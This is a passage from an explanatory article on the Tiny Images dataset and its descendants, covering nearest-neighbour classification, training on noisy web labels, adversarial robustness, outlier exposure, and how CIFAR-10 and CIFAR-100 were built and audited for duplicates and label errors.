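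Programs now usually compare pictures by their features, which are lists of numbers computed by a neural network. The network has learned to give similar lists to pictures of similar things, even when their pixels have little in common. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, to compute features for ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, and stored them with the pictures' labels. To classify a new picture, their program found its nearest neighbours and took a vote among their labels. It picked the right class out of 1,000 for 83.5% of new pictures, compared with 86.3% for a simple classifier trained on the same features. When the researchers gave the 50 nearest neighbours and their labels to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model and had it choose the class, the score rose to 88.5%. Without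 the neighbours, Gemini scored 69.6%.

They also found that giving each neighbour an equal vote, as Tiny Images did, became less accurate as the number of neighbours grew, because distant neighbours counted too much. Weighting each vote by the neighbour's rank fixed this.

As in 2008, storing more pictures helped, but with diminishing returns. The error was 41% with one stored picture per class, and it kept falling as the researchers enlarged the store to around a billion pictures, which another network had labelled. The improvement was roughly logarithmic, with the largest gains between one and ten pictures per class.

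What has changed most is the fate of rare classes. Geirhos and colleagues stored 50 pictures of each of 9,999 species, left one species out, and then added pictures of it a few at a time. Five to ten were enough for a large improvement. Before they had added any, the program already placed the new species in the right genus 35% of the time. This is the transfer that the makers of Tiny Images had asked for: the network learns from other pictures what distinguishes animals, and a handful of examples supplies the name. (Deleting a stored picture also ends its influence on the vote at once, unless the network itself learned from it.)

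Neighbour voting has become a routine test of features because it needs no further training. *Growing to See* (2026) uses it this way, drawing neighbours from all of ImageNet's training pictures. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) examines how often similar pictures show the same thing, a question the makers of Tiny Images put to three volunteers. It counts how many of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours share its class, grouped by WordNet category.

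Later research gives less support to relying on quantity alone. In tests on satellite pictures, *Less Is More* (2026) found that neighbour voting worked better with features learned from carefully chosen subsets of an archive than from the whole archive. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that models trained on captioned web pictures need exponentially more examples of a concept for each equal gain in accuracy, and do poorly on rare concepts.

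In *SearchAD* (2026), a test of searching driving photographs for 90 kinds of object, models still generally found common things such as traffic cones and hydrants more easily than rare ones.

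## Can a neural network learn from the dataset when half its labels are wrong?

A neural network can learn from the dataset if the classes are clearly distinct and training stops early enough. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2020) trained standard neural networks on Tiny Images pictures with only the search words as labels. These networks scored higher than the same designs trained on hand-checked pictures.

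The nearest-neighbour method coped with wrong labels by taking a vote among 80 neighbours. A neural network instead adjusts its parameters, often millions of them, so that its answers match the labels in its training set. A large enough network can eventually match all the labels, including the wrong ones.

### Ten classes with unchecked labels

To make CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky paid students to look through the Tiny Images pictures filed under the nouns for ten classes, such as "dog" and "ship", and reject the mislabelled ones. Yilmaz and Heckel used the same nouns (for dogs, these included "puppy", "pekingese" and "chihuahua") but kept the pictures that the students would have rejected.

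The researchers tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,000 pictures that also came from Tiny Images, so the training pictures included many copies and near-copies of the test pictures. For each test picture, they listed the 100 closest training pictures by each of two similarity measures, looked through them, and removed any that shared the test picture's main object, a secondary object or its background. A simple distance cut-off could not have replaced this check, because for one bird picture, a different picture was closer (7.69) than an almost identical copy (7.76).

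This left 426,500 pictures, spread unevenly over the ten classes, and about half of them had the wrong label. The pictures labeled "dog" included a screenshot, a person and a wheel. Searches for "mouser", one of the nouns for cats, had mostly returned toy guns and the listings of an electronics distributor of that name. Searches for "tomcat" had returned a fighter jet, a type of insect and web server software.

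About 213,000 of the 426,500 pictures were correctly labelled, more than four times the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. The experiment therefore compared a small clean set with a much larger one that had both more correct labels and more wrong ones.

Yilmaz and Heckel used early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted all its labels. ResNet-18, for example, did best after about 30 epochs (passes through the training set). The table gives the share of CIFAR-10.1 pictures that each network classified correctly.

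| Network | Trained on 50,000 checked pictures | Trained on 426,500 unchecked pictures | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | 87.5% | 94.15% | 6.65 |
| Shake-Shake | 87.6% | 93.6% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 92.15% | 6.95 |
| DenseNet | 85.25% | 91.35% | 6.1 |
| VGG-16 | 84.65% | 89.9% | 5.25 |
| PNASNet | 81.25% | 89.55% | 8.3 |

Each figure is the highest test score the network reached at any point in training. Choosing the stopping point by test score makes the figures in both columns slightly too high.

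The gains are probably too large for another reason. In their introduction, Yilmaz and Heckel give an error of 7% for the best model trained on CIFAR-10 and 5.85% for their own best. The 5.85% matches PyramidNet's 94.15% accuracy in the table, but the best network there trained on checked pictures has an error of 12.4%. The 7% probably comes from tests of other people's models by Recht and colleagues, who made CIFAR-10.1, because Yilmaz and Heckel cite them beside it. If so, the table's networks trained on CIFAR-10 fell well short of what careful training could achieve.

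Compared with 7%, the advantage of the unchecked pictures shrinks to 1.15 points, or 23 of the 2,000 test pictures, which could easily be chance. Better training might also have helped the networks in the other column. The safest conclusion is that free labels, half of them wrong, did at least as well as 50,000 checked ones.

In a second experiment, with larger pictures, Yilmaz and Heckel collected 1.45 million Flickr pictures that users had tagged with the names of 100 ImageNet classes. They used only pictures from 2014 to 2019, long after ImageNet's were collected, to avoid overlap with the test pictures. Between 10% and 50% of the labels were right, depending on the class. A ResNet-50 network had an error of 10.56% after training on these pictures, and 15% after training on ImageNet's 130,000 checked pictures of the same classes. Here too the larger set probably had more correctly labelled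 pictures, since even 10% of 1.45 million is 145,000.

The number of correctly labeled pictures does seem to be what matters. In a third experiment, Yilmaz and Heckel replaced part of CIFAR-10's training set with unchecked pictures. As they replaced more, accuracy fell if they swapped in one unchecked picture for each checked one but rose if they swapped in ten, even though a growing share of the labels was wrong.

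### Why stopping early works

Each training step shifts the network's parameters slightly in a direction that reduces its errors. Thousands of correctly labelled frog pictures have colours and shapes in common, so they produce similar shifts, which add up. A wheel labelled "dog" and a screenshot labelled "dog" have little in common, so the network has to memorise each separately, which takes longer. Partway through training, the network has learned the classes but few of the wrong labels.

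Yilmaz and Heckel could see this because their training set included the 10,000 pictures of CIFAR-10's original test set, whose labels people had checked. After about 30 epochs, ResNet-18 gave nearly all of these pictures the right label but matched only about 65% of the labels in the whole training set. If half the labels were correct and the network had learned all of those, the other 15 points came from wrong labels, so it had learned about three in ten of the wrong labels. That is more than the "very few" that Yilmaz and Heckel describe. Some wrong labels were probably easy to learn because they followed a pattern, like the toy guns labelled "cat".

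The mathematics is clearest for a simplified network whose answers change almost in proportion to its parameters. Let y be the list of training labels and f<sub>t</sub> the network's answers after t steps. The remaining error is then approximately

‖y − f<sub>t</sub>‖² ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − ησ<sub>i</sub>²)<sup>2t</sup> ⟨y, v<sub>i</sub>⟩²

Each v<sub>i</sub> is a pattern of labels across the whole training set, and ⟨y, v<sub>i</sub>⟩ measures how much of that pattern the dataset's labels contain. The step size is η, and σ<sub>i</sub>² measures how quickly this network design learns the pattern. If ησ² is 0.1 for one pattern and 0.001 for another, then after 50 steps about 0.003% (0.9<sup>100</sup>) of the first pattern's error remains, and about 90% (0.999<sup>100</sup>) of the second's. Correct labels consist mostly of patterns that the network learns quickly, while wrong labels contain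 much more of the patterns it learns slowly.

Theorists have proved this for two-layer networks with far more parameters than they need. Yilmaz and Heckel offer it only as intuition for practical networks, but they found the same behaviour in a much simpler model, which computed 72,000 fixed random features of each picture and learned only how to weight them. The model scored best on unchecked pictures after about 70,000 steps, long before it had fitted its training labels as closely as it could.

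### What the method cannot do

Yilmaz and Heckel recommend including a small set of pictures with checked labels in the training data and stopping training when the network gets nearly all of them right. The method therefore still needs some human labelling, although far less than CIFAR-10 did.

Early stopping also fails when classes overlap. Yilmaz and Heckel added 35 ImageNet classes to their original 100, most of them close in meaning to another class, and the network trained on Flickr pictures then did worse overall than the one trained on checked pictures. It was still better on most classes but did extremely badly on a few. For example, it mistook many ice lollies for ice cream, because people on Flickr use both tags for the same pictures. Stopping training at a different point can't fix this, because the wrong labels are as consistent as the right ones.

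Yilmaz and Heckel consider overlap between classes the main obstacle to using more of them, because a longer list contains finer distinctions. This is a serious limit for Tiny Images, whose 75,062 nouns included both "dog" and "puppy". Yilmaz and Heckel's success with ten well-separated classes does not show that a network could have learned all those nouns from the search results.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Yilmaz and Heckel randomly changed 45% of the labels in CIFAR-10's checked training set, so that a horse might be labelled "ship". They compared this with an equally large sample of their unchecked pictures, with about the same share of wrong labels. When training ran too long, the random errors did much more damage than the real ones. Many of the real errors were pictures that belonged to none of the ten classes. A wheel labelled "dog" teaches the network something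 false about wheels, but the network is never tested on wheels, whereas a horse labelled "ship" directly contradicts the correctly labelled horses.

Uniform background noise, which the makers of Tiny Images had hoped for, turned out to be the more harmful kind for a network learning a few classes. Many experiments simulate label noise by changing labels at random, so they can make web data look worse than it is.

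### The pictures without their labels

Other researchers ignored the search words and used only the pictures. Krizhevsky did this first with CIFAR-10 in 2009. He wanted a network to learn useful features, such as edges, from about 2 million Tiny Images pictures before it saw any labels. One of the dataset's makers had already tried this with the same kind of model, but it learned only noisy, meaningless features.

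The model was a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of units for the pixels and one layer of hidden units. Training compares each picture with the version the model rebuilds from its hidden units, and adjusts the connections to favour the real one. Krizhevsky's first attempt, with 8,000 hidden units, failed too. He then trained 26 small models, 25 on 8-by-8-pixel patches and one on the whole picture shrunk to that size, and these learned to detect edges.

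With a faster program that spread the work over several machines, he finally trained a model with 10,000 hidden units on whole pictures. At first, most of the units only copied single pixels, and this lasted so long that training could seem to have finished before they turned into edge detectors. A classifier using these features did far better on CIFAR-10 than one using raw pixels. His best result came from a neural network that started with the features and adjusted them using the labelled pictures.

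#### Protection against small malicious changes

An attacker can make a network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people hardly notice. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each of the 3,072 numbers that encode a picture by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this problem, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unchanged pictures correctly and 0% of attacked ones.

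The main defence is adversarial training, in which the program attacks every training picture and trains the network to classify the attacked version correctly. This needs much more data than ordinary training. In a simplified mathematical model with two classes, if n₀ labelled examples are enough for fair accuracy on unchanged data, fair accuracy under attack takes roughly n₀ × ε²√(d/n₀) examples, ignoring constants and a logarithm. Here d is the number of values in each example and ε is the size of the attack. If d/n₀ is a million and ε is 0.3, that is 90 times as many.

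Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in this model the extra examples need no labels. This is because robustness mostly requires the network's answer to stay the same when the picture changes slightly, and one can train for that without knowing the right answer. If only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant to the classes, the method still works, but it needs twice as many relevant examples as it would if all were relevant, and so four times as many in total.

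To try this on real pictures, they trained a network to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh, "none of these", and ran it over Tiny Images. They kept the 50,000 pictures that scored highest for each class, leaving out any that were close to a test picture. This gave them 500,000 pictures, about 0.6% of the dataset. They used an ordinary network to label each picture, then trained a new network adversarially on these pictures and CIFAR-10.

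The new network got 62.5% of attacked pictures right, compared with 55.4% for the previous best method, and its accuracy on unchanged pictures rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same 500,000 pictures gave 96.4% accuracy on unchanged pictures and 0% on attacked ones, so the extra data helped only when combined with adversarial training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used Tiny Images in the same way and also improved on the best earlier results.

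The search words contributed nothing to these gains, and even accurate labels would have added little. In a similar test on photographs of house numbers, replacing the network's guessed labels with the true ones raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The choice of pictures mattered more. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) repeated the selection with a different classifier and gained 0.71 points from that change alone. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra pictures added 1.83 points. But pictures further down the ranking are less likely to belong to any CIFAR-10 class.

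#### Examples of "none of the classes"

A network trained on ten classes often assigns high confidence to one of them when given a picture of something else. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used Tiny Images to train networks to give low confidence in such cases. They removed the CIFAR pictures from the collection, then trained a CIFAR-10 network a little further to predict the right class for CIFAR-10 pictures and to spread its probability evenly over all ten classes for Tiny Images pictures. Low confidence was then a sign that a picture belonged to none of the ten classes.

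The test used kinds of pictures that were absent from the network's training. When set to flag 95% of these pictures, the detector also wrongly flagged 34.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures before the extra training and 9.5% afterwards. For CIFAR-100, the false alarm rate fell from 62.7% to 38.5%.

The method needed very little of the dataset. The experiments often used about 1% of it, and 50,000 pictures worked almost as well. Variety mattered more than quantity. A CIFAR-100 network hardly improved when its foreign examples all came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Pictures generated by a neural network were also a poor substitute, giving a false alarm rate of 37.3%, compared with 11.8% for Tiny Images in the same test. The dataset was useful here because it was so disordered, which was a handicap for recognition.

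### What replaced Tiny Images after 2020

For this last use, the replacement is a cleaned subset of the same dataset, 300,000 pictures that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer on their code page, *Outlier Exposure*. They removed pictures of the CIFAR classes and of the classes in two collections of scenes, as well as pictures with "divisive metadata". An example in the manual of the software library pytorch-ood, also titled *Outlier Exposure*, uses this subset.

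Newer models may not need such examples. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) used features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned web pictures, to spot foreign pictures on CIFAR-10 without any training examples. Their results matched or beat the best earlier ones.

Robustness researchers turned to generated pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues wrote that their method made it possible to avoid Tiny Images, which its makers had withdrawn by then. They used a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures, and trained it only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. They then generated 100 million new pictures with it, labelled these with an ordinary network, and adversarially trained a final network on both sets.

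Training with a million crude, blurry pictures, drawn at random from a simple statistical summary of each class, still raised accuracy under attack by 0.93 points. The researchers attributed this to variety, since a generated picture is new, whereas a cropped or recoloured training picture is very close to the original.

The table gives RobustBench's scores for CIFAR-10 pictures under attack. RobustBench tests all the networks with the same set of attacks, which is harder to withstand than the set Carmon and colleagues used, so their network scores lower here.

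| Year | Extra training pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 500,000 from Tiny Images | 59.53% |
| 2020 | none | 57.14% |
| 2020 | selected from Tiny Images | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated, better generator | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The two networks from 2020 have the same design, so Tiny Images added almost 9 points that year. Within a year, generated pictures had made up the whole difference. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 network, which was trained with almost the same procedure as earlier work but a different generator. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 42.67%, compared with 36.88% for the best network that had used outside pictures.

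Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network at the bottom of the table. They also varied the size of the network and the number and quality of the generated pictures, fitted a formula to the results, and predicted that accuracy on attacked pictures would level off near 90%. A small test they ran suggested that people would also score about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer look like what their label says. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

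*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks their network first on CIFAR-10. That may reflect a lack of recent competitors as much as a real limit, since *VanillaBench* (2026) lists 98 networks in this category, none dated later than 2024.

The scores may also be too high. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, found that the generated pictures resemble the test pictures much more closely than the original training pictures do. The generator never sees the test set, but among many millions of pictures some will resemble a test picture by chance. Training on only the 1% of generated pictures most similar to the test set gave about the same robustness as training on all of them. Yilmaz and Heckel avoided this advantage by removing look-alikes from their training set by hand, which nobody could do for 300 million pictures.

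Generated pictures still depend partly on Tiny Images, because the generator learned from CIFAR-10, which is a subset of that collection. But researchers no longer need the 500,000 extra pictures that nobody had checked.

### Recognition models trained on billions of web pictures

Large recognition models now learn from far more web pictures than Tiny Images contained. Some learn from captions, which are noisy labels just as search words are, while others, such as DINOv2, use no text at all. Their makers also select which pictures to use, typically discarding about nine in ten.

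DataComp-1B, released in 2023, contains 1.4 billion pictures selected from 12.8 billion candidates. The selected pictures were those that an existing model rated as fitting their captions and that resembled pictures in ImageNet. To train DINOv2, also from 2023, Meta's researchers reduced 1.2 billion web pictures to 142 million, mostly by finding pictures similar to those in existing curated datasets. For its successor, DINOv3, released in August 2025, they started with about 17 billion public Instagram pictures, grouped similar ones, and sampled across the groups to keep very common subjects from crowding out rare ones. That left about 1.7 billion.

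| Training set | Candidates | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pictures from Tiny Images (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) | 79 million | 500,000 | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 (2023) | 1.2 billion | 142 million | 12% |
| DataComp-1B (2023) | 12.8 billion | 1.4 billion | 11% |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 17 billion | 1.7 billion | 10% |

These selections resemble the work of Carmon and colleagues, who used a network trained on checked pictures to choose which Tiny Images pictures to add. Web-scale training therefore still relies partly on human labelling, since the hand-checked ImageNet helped determine which web pictures went into DataComp-1B and DINOv2's training set. Yilmaz and Heckel collected their pictures from Flickr rather than Google because Google's search already used programs trained on human-checked labels, and they wanted to find out what a network could learn without that help.

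## How were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 made from it, and how sound are they?

A group at the University of Toronto paid students to pick the pictures out of Tiny Images by hand, one class at a time, following written rules. The resulting sets are good for showing which of two networks is better, but worse for predicting how often a network will be right about new pictures. This is partly because some test pictures have near-copies in the training set, but mainly because new pictures from the same source have proved harder, even when researchers match them carefully to the old ones.

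### Why the group needed labels

Alex Krizhevsky, who created the sets with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, needed to test whether the features he had learned from unlabelled pictures helped a program recognise objects. This required counting a classifier's mistakes, and the search words were too unreliable to use as the correct labels. The sets take their name from the initials of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the project.

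### How the students chose the pictures

Every picture already had a rough label, so the students only had to throw out the mislabeled pictures. Each student took one class and looked at all the pictures found by searching for the class word. A single noun had at most about 3,000 pictures, which was too few for a class of 6,000, so the student also went through the pictures for the noun's hyponyms in WordNet. For ships, these included "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate".

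The main test on the instruction sheet, which Krizhevsky reprinted, was whether a student would be quite likely to use the class name when asked for a single basic word for the picture's main object. Students rejected cartoons, line drawings and pictures with two equally prominent objects, even if both belonged to the class. They kept unusual viewpoints, partly hidden objects and cluttered backgrounds. If a word had two meanings, like "mouse", only the main one counted.

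The sheet also told them that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly excluding one. That suits a test set, but it favours pictures that are easy to recognise.

Krizhevsky paid the students by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and his group checked every label they submitted. He then removed duplicates and put 5,000 randomly chosen pictures of each class into the training set and 1,000 into the test set.

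CIFAR-100 has 600 pictures in each of 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five, such as reptiles (crocodile, dinosaur, lizard, snake and turtle). It shares no class with CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky describes the method as the same as for CIFAR-10, except that students could accept several objects in one picture if the class had a plural name, such as "apples". The students seem to have applied the rules more loosely, since Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, report that CIFAR-100 also contains line drawings and cartoons, which the published rules forbid.

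The nouns chosen for each class gave some CIFAR-10 classes an odd mix of pictures. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) matched each CIFAR-10 picture to its exact copy in Tiny Images to find the search word it came from. The most common noun in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and "stealth fighter" comes third. Their follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), gives the counts for the test set. About two thirds of its dogs came from words for toy dogs, such as "pekingese", "maltese" and "chihuahua", so accuracy on that class mostly measures how well a classifier recognizes toy dogs. A third of its cats came from "tabby" and "tabby cat". Presumably the students reached those branches of WordNet first and stopped when they had enough pictures.

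### The near-duplicates that remained

In the instruction sheet, the group told students not to worry much about duplicates because it would remove them later. Krizhevsky's program compared pictures pixel by pixel and rejected those that were too similar, with a threshold loose enough to catch re-saved copies of the same file. But this method missed many copies that had been cropped, shifted or recoloured.

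Duplicate images do the most harm when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, because a model can then classify the test image correctly by memorising the training image. The random split had about a 28% chance (2 × 1/6 × 5/6) of separating any given pair this way.

To find such pairs, Barz and Denzler trained a small network on the training set and used its features to find the closest training picture to each test picture. One person then judged the pairs by eye, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. In CIFAR-10, 286 test pictures had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had one elsewhere in the test set, which together make 3.25% of the test set. In CIFAR-100 the counts were 891 and 104, or about 10%. (Their abstract describes both totals as copies in the training set, but the share with copies there is 2.9% and 8.9%.)

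"Do We Train on Test Data?" (Barz and Denzler, 2020) suggests that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates than CIFAR-10 because its classes are narrower, and it is easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 of maple trees. The cockroach class, with only 100 test pictures, had 33 duplicates. CIFAR-100 also contains some exact copies, while CIFAR-10 has none, so Krizhevsky may never have run his duplicate filter on CIFAR-100.

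ResNet-110, a standard network, made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test pictures that had a copy in the training set, and misclassified 2.9% of such pictures in CIFAR-100. Its error rates on the full test sets were 5.3% for CIFAR-10 and 26.1% for CIFAR-100.

Recht and colleagues found far more duplicates in CIFAR-10, about 800, or 8% of the test set, partly because they defined duplicates differently. They counted two pictures as near-duplicates if both showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for small shifts and changes in zoom, colour and stretching. Barz and Denzler mainly counted pictures from the same camera shot, and included different shots only if they were hard to tell apart at first glance. Two photographs of a parked car taken a few seconds apart would always count under the first definition, but only sometimes under the second.

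Recht and colleagues also searched more widely, looking at the ten closest training pictures by each of two measures, while Barz and Denzler looked at only the closest one. This difference probably matters at least as much, because *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) reports many near-duplicates even in the cleaned version of CIFAR-10 that Barz and Denzler published.

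The highest count of overlap between the test and training pictures comes from *Datamodels* (2022). Nine crowd workers saw each test picture beside the ten training pictures that most influenced how networks classified it, and marked any that clearly came from the same scene. For about 10% of test pictures, more than half of the workers marked the same training picture.

| Count | What counted as a duplicate | Training pictures examined per test picture | Share of CIFAR-10 test pictures |
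|---|---|---|---|
| Barz and Denzler | same camera shot, or hard to tell apart | 1 | 2.9% |
| Recht and colleagues | same object in the same pose | 10 by each of two measures | 8% |
| *Datamodels* | same scene | 10 | 10% |

### How much the duplicates inflate scores

If a share p of the test pictures have near-duplicates in the training set, a network's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on the other pictures + p × accuracy on the duplicates

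Recht and colleagues worked this out for a network with 93% accuracy, assuming that the share of duplicates, p, is 8% and that the network gets every duplicate right. Then 0.93 = 0.92 × a + 0.08, where a is the network's accuracy on the other pictures, so a is 0.85 / 0.92, or 92.4%. The duplicates therefore add only 0.6 points to its accuracy. If p were 10%, they would add 0.8 points.

The effect is so small because the network already gets most pictures right, and the duplicates can add little to its accuracy. They matter more on CIFAR-100, which is harder. By the same formula, Barz and Denzler's figures for ResNet-110 imply that its accuracy there falls from 73.9% to 71.6%.

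Barz and Denzler also replaced all the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and tested six networks on the result, which they called ciFAIR. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The abstract's "drop in classification accuracy of between 9% and 14%" is the relative increase in errors, not a loss of 9 to 14 percentage points. The networks ranked in the same order on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two that had been 0.01 points apart changed places.

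Removing the duplicates explains only part of the rise. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, leaving them out should have raised the error rate from 5.3% to 5.4%, but with the replacements it reached 5.8%. These figures imply that the network got at least 51 of the 325 replacement pictures wrong, or 16%, about three times its error rate on the rest. Barz and Denzler had chosen the replacements from the same source and under the same rules as the original pictures.

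### A second test set from the same source

Recht and colleagues had run into the same problem on a larger scale when they built CIFAR-10.1. They built it to find out whether ten years of competition on one public test set had produced networks that did well on those 10,000 pictures but on little else.

They took the 25 most common nouns in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One researcher took the students' role, looking at the CIFAR-10 pictures for each noun and picking similar ones from those left in Tiny Images, following the original instruction sheet. A second researcher took Krizhevsky's role and rejected anything unclear. They drew 2,000 pictures at random from about 9,000 candidates, keeping the original proportions of nouns. They also checked each picture by eye against its ten nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10 and replaced any near-duplicates. They ran no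 networks on the pictures until the set was finished.

Every network did worse on the new set. The table shows some of the results from 2019.

| Program | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
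| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

The models' ranking hardly changed. Their accuracy on the new test set is roughly 1.69 × their original accuracy − 72.7, which predicts 85.3% for ResNet-110. Each point gained on the old test set therefore corresponds to about 1.7 points on the new one.

### Why the new pictures are harder

These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 2,000 pictures is about 1.2 points. Near-duplicates account for 0.6 points. Recht and colleagues also tuned a VGG network's training settings to the new test set, but this raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

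The newest networks lost the least accuracy on the new test set. If researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set, as most people in the field would have guessed, the newest should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues point out that this does not rule out a form of tuning that makes every network's accuracy drop by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact.

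The new pictures also look like the same kind of picture as the old ones. A network trained to tell which of the two test sets a picture came from was right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding half of the new set to the training data barely improved accuracy on the other half. People did not find the new pictures harder either. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that most networks got wrong, 500 from the old test set and 115 from the new, and scored on average 0.8 points higher on the new ones. The test was small, and the researchers call it preliminary.

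Their best explanation is that small differences in how people select pictures have a large effect on networks' accuracy. They showed this on ImageNet by building three new test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. All the labels were correct, and the sets differed only in how often crowd workers had picked each picture as an example of its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set workers had picked least often and 2.1 points higher on the set they had picked most often.

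The choices for CIFAR-10 probably differed because the Toronto students picked first. They were told to leave out doubtful pictures, so the suitable pictures still in Tiny Images probably included many that they had passed over. Recht and colleagues kept their set small to avoid using up the good candidates, but that would not help if the clearest pictures had already been taken. Barz and Denzler's replacement pictures also support this explanation. ResNet-110 misclassified about 16% of them and 15% of the pictures in CIFAR-10.1, although separate teams had selected the two sets.

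On this reading, 93% on CIFAR-10 was an accurate score for pictures that people had found easy to name, but it was a poor prediction of accuracy on harder pictures, including others from the same collection.

### What researchers use CIFAR for now

Most researchers need CIFAR-10 mainly for ranking networks. According to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, more than 15,000 papers include CIFAR-10 results. The essay also reports that networks rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, though accuracy does not carry over from one dataset to another. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, an audit that corrected wrong labels, found that they do not change the ranking either.

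Both sets are still widely used. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) counted the datasets in 56 papers on altering pictures for training. ImageNet made up 18.6% of uses, CIFAR-100 11.3% and CIFAR-10 10.3%. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) found that CIFAR-10, used in 38 papers, was the most common dataset in research on attacks that copy a network by querying it.

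Much recent work uses CIFAR-10 as a quick test of training methods. One benchmark measures how long a network takes to reach 94% accuracy. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) reports 1.348 seconds on a single graphics chip, compared with 1.359 seconds for the method it improves on. Runs this short let researchers repeat an experiment many times. Each search in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) covered between 128 and 512 combinations of settings.

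These papers study Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters at each training step. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, developers have used Muon to train large language models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5. *Muon-C* (2026) trains a picture generator on CIFAR-10 and projects that its version of Muon would reach a set quality in 5.45 hours, compared with 6.36 for Adam, an older method.

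Near-duplicates are unlikely to mislead anyone in such comparisons, because duplicates that every network gets right shrink the differences slightly but don't change the order. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports 93.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained with Muon and 92.37% for one trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. If duplicates made up 8% of the test set and both networks got them all right, the gap on the remaining pictures would be 1.64 points, instead of 1.51 on the full test set.

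### The people in CIFAR-100

One of the 20 groups in CIFAR-100 is "people", made up of the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Each class has 600 pictures, so the set includes 3,000 photographs of people, many of them children, from a collection its makers have withdrawn. The withdrawal did not extend to CIFAR, and Krizhevsky's page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, still offers both sets for download. The 2026 experiment that compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW also used CIFAR-100.

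The students' class names replaced the search words, so none of the slurs in Tiny Images became a CIFAR label. But the photographs came from the same search engines, and presumably nobody asked the people in them for permission.

Sites that distribute the data provide little information about this. The UC Irvine ML Repository's page on CIFAR-10 warns that pictures from the web may contain sensitive information and mentions the retraction of Tiny Images, although CIFAR-10 has no classes for people. On Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, the sections on annotators, personal information and bias in the CIFAR-100 description were blank, and the page showed 66,903 downloads in the previous month.

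## How many labels are wrong in standard image datasets, and does it matter?

At least 0.5% of the test labels in CIFAR-10 are wrong, as are at least 5.9% in CIFAR-100 and 11 to 12% in ImageNet. All three sets are far cleaner than Tiny Images, where more than half of the labels were wrong. A wrong test label usually lowers a model's score, but it raises the score of a model that makes the same mistake. Label errors hardly mattered while models' error rates were much higher than the share of wrong labels. That is no longer true of the best models, and some of them score well partly because they have learned to repeat the label errors.

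### Four kinds of fault

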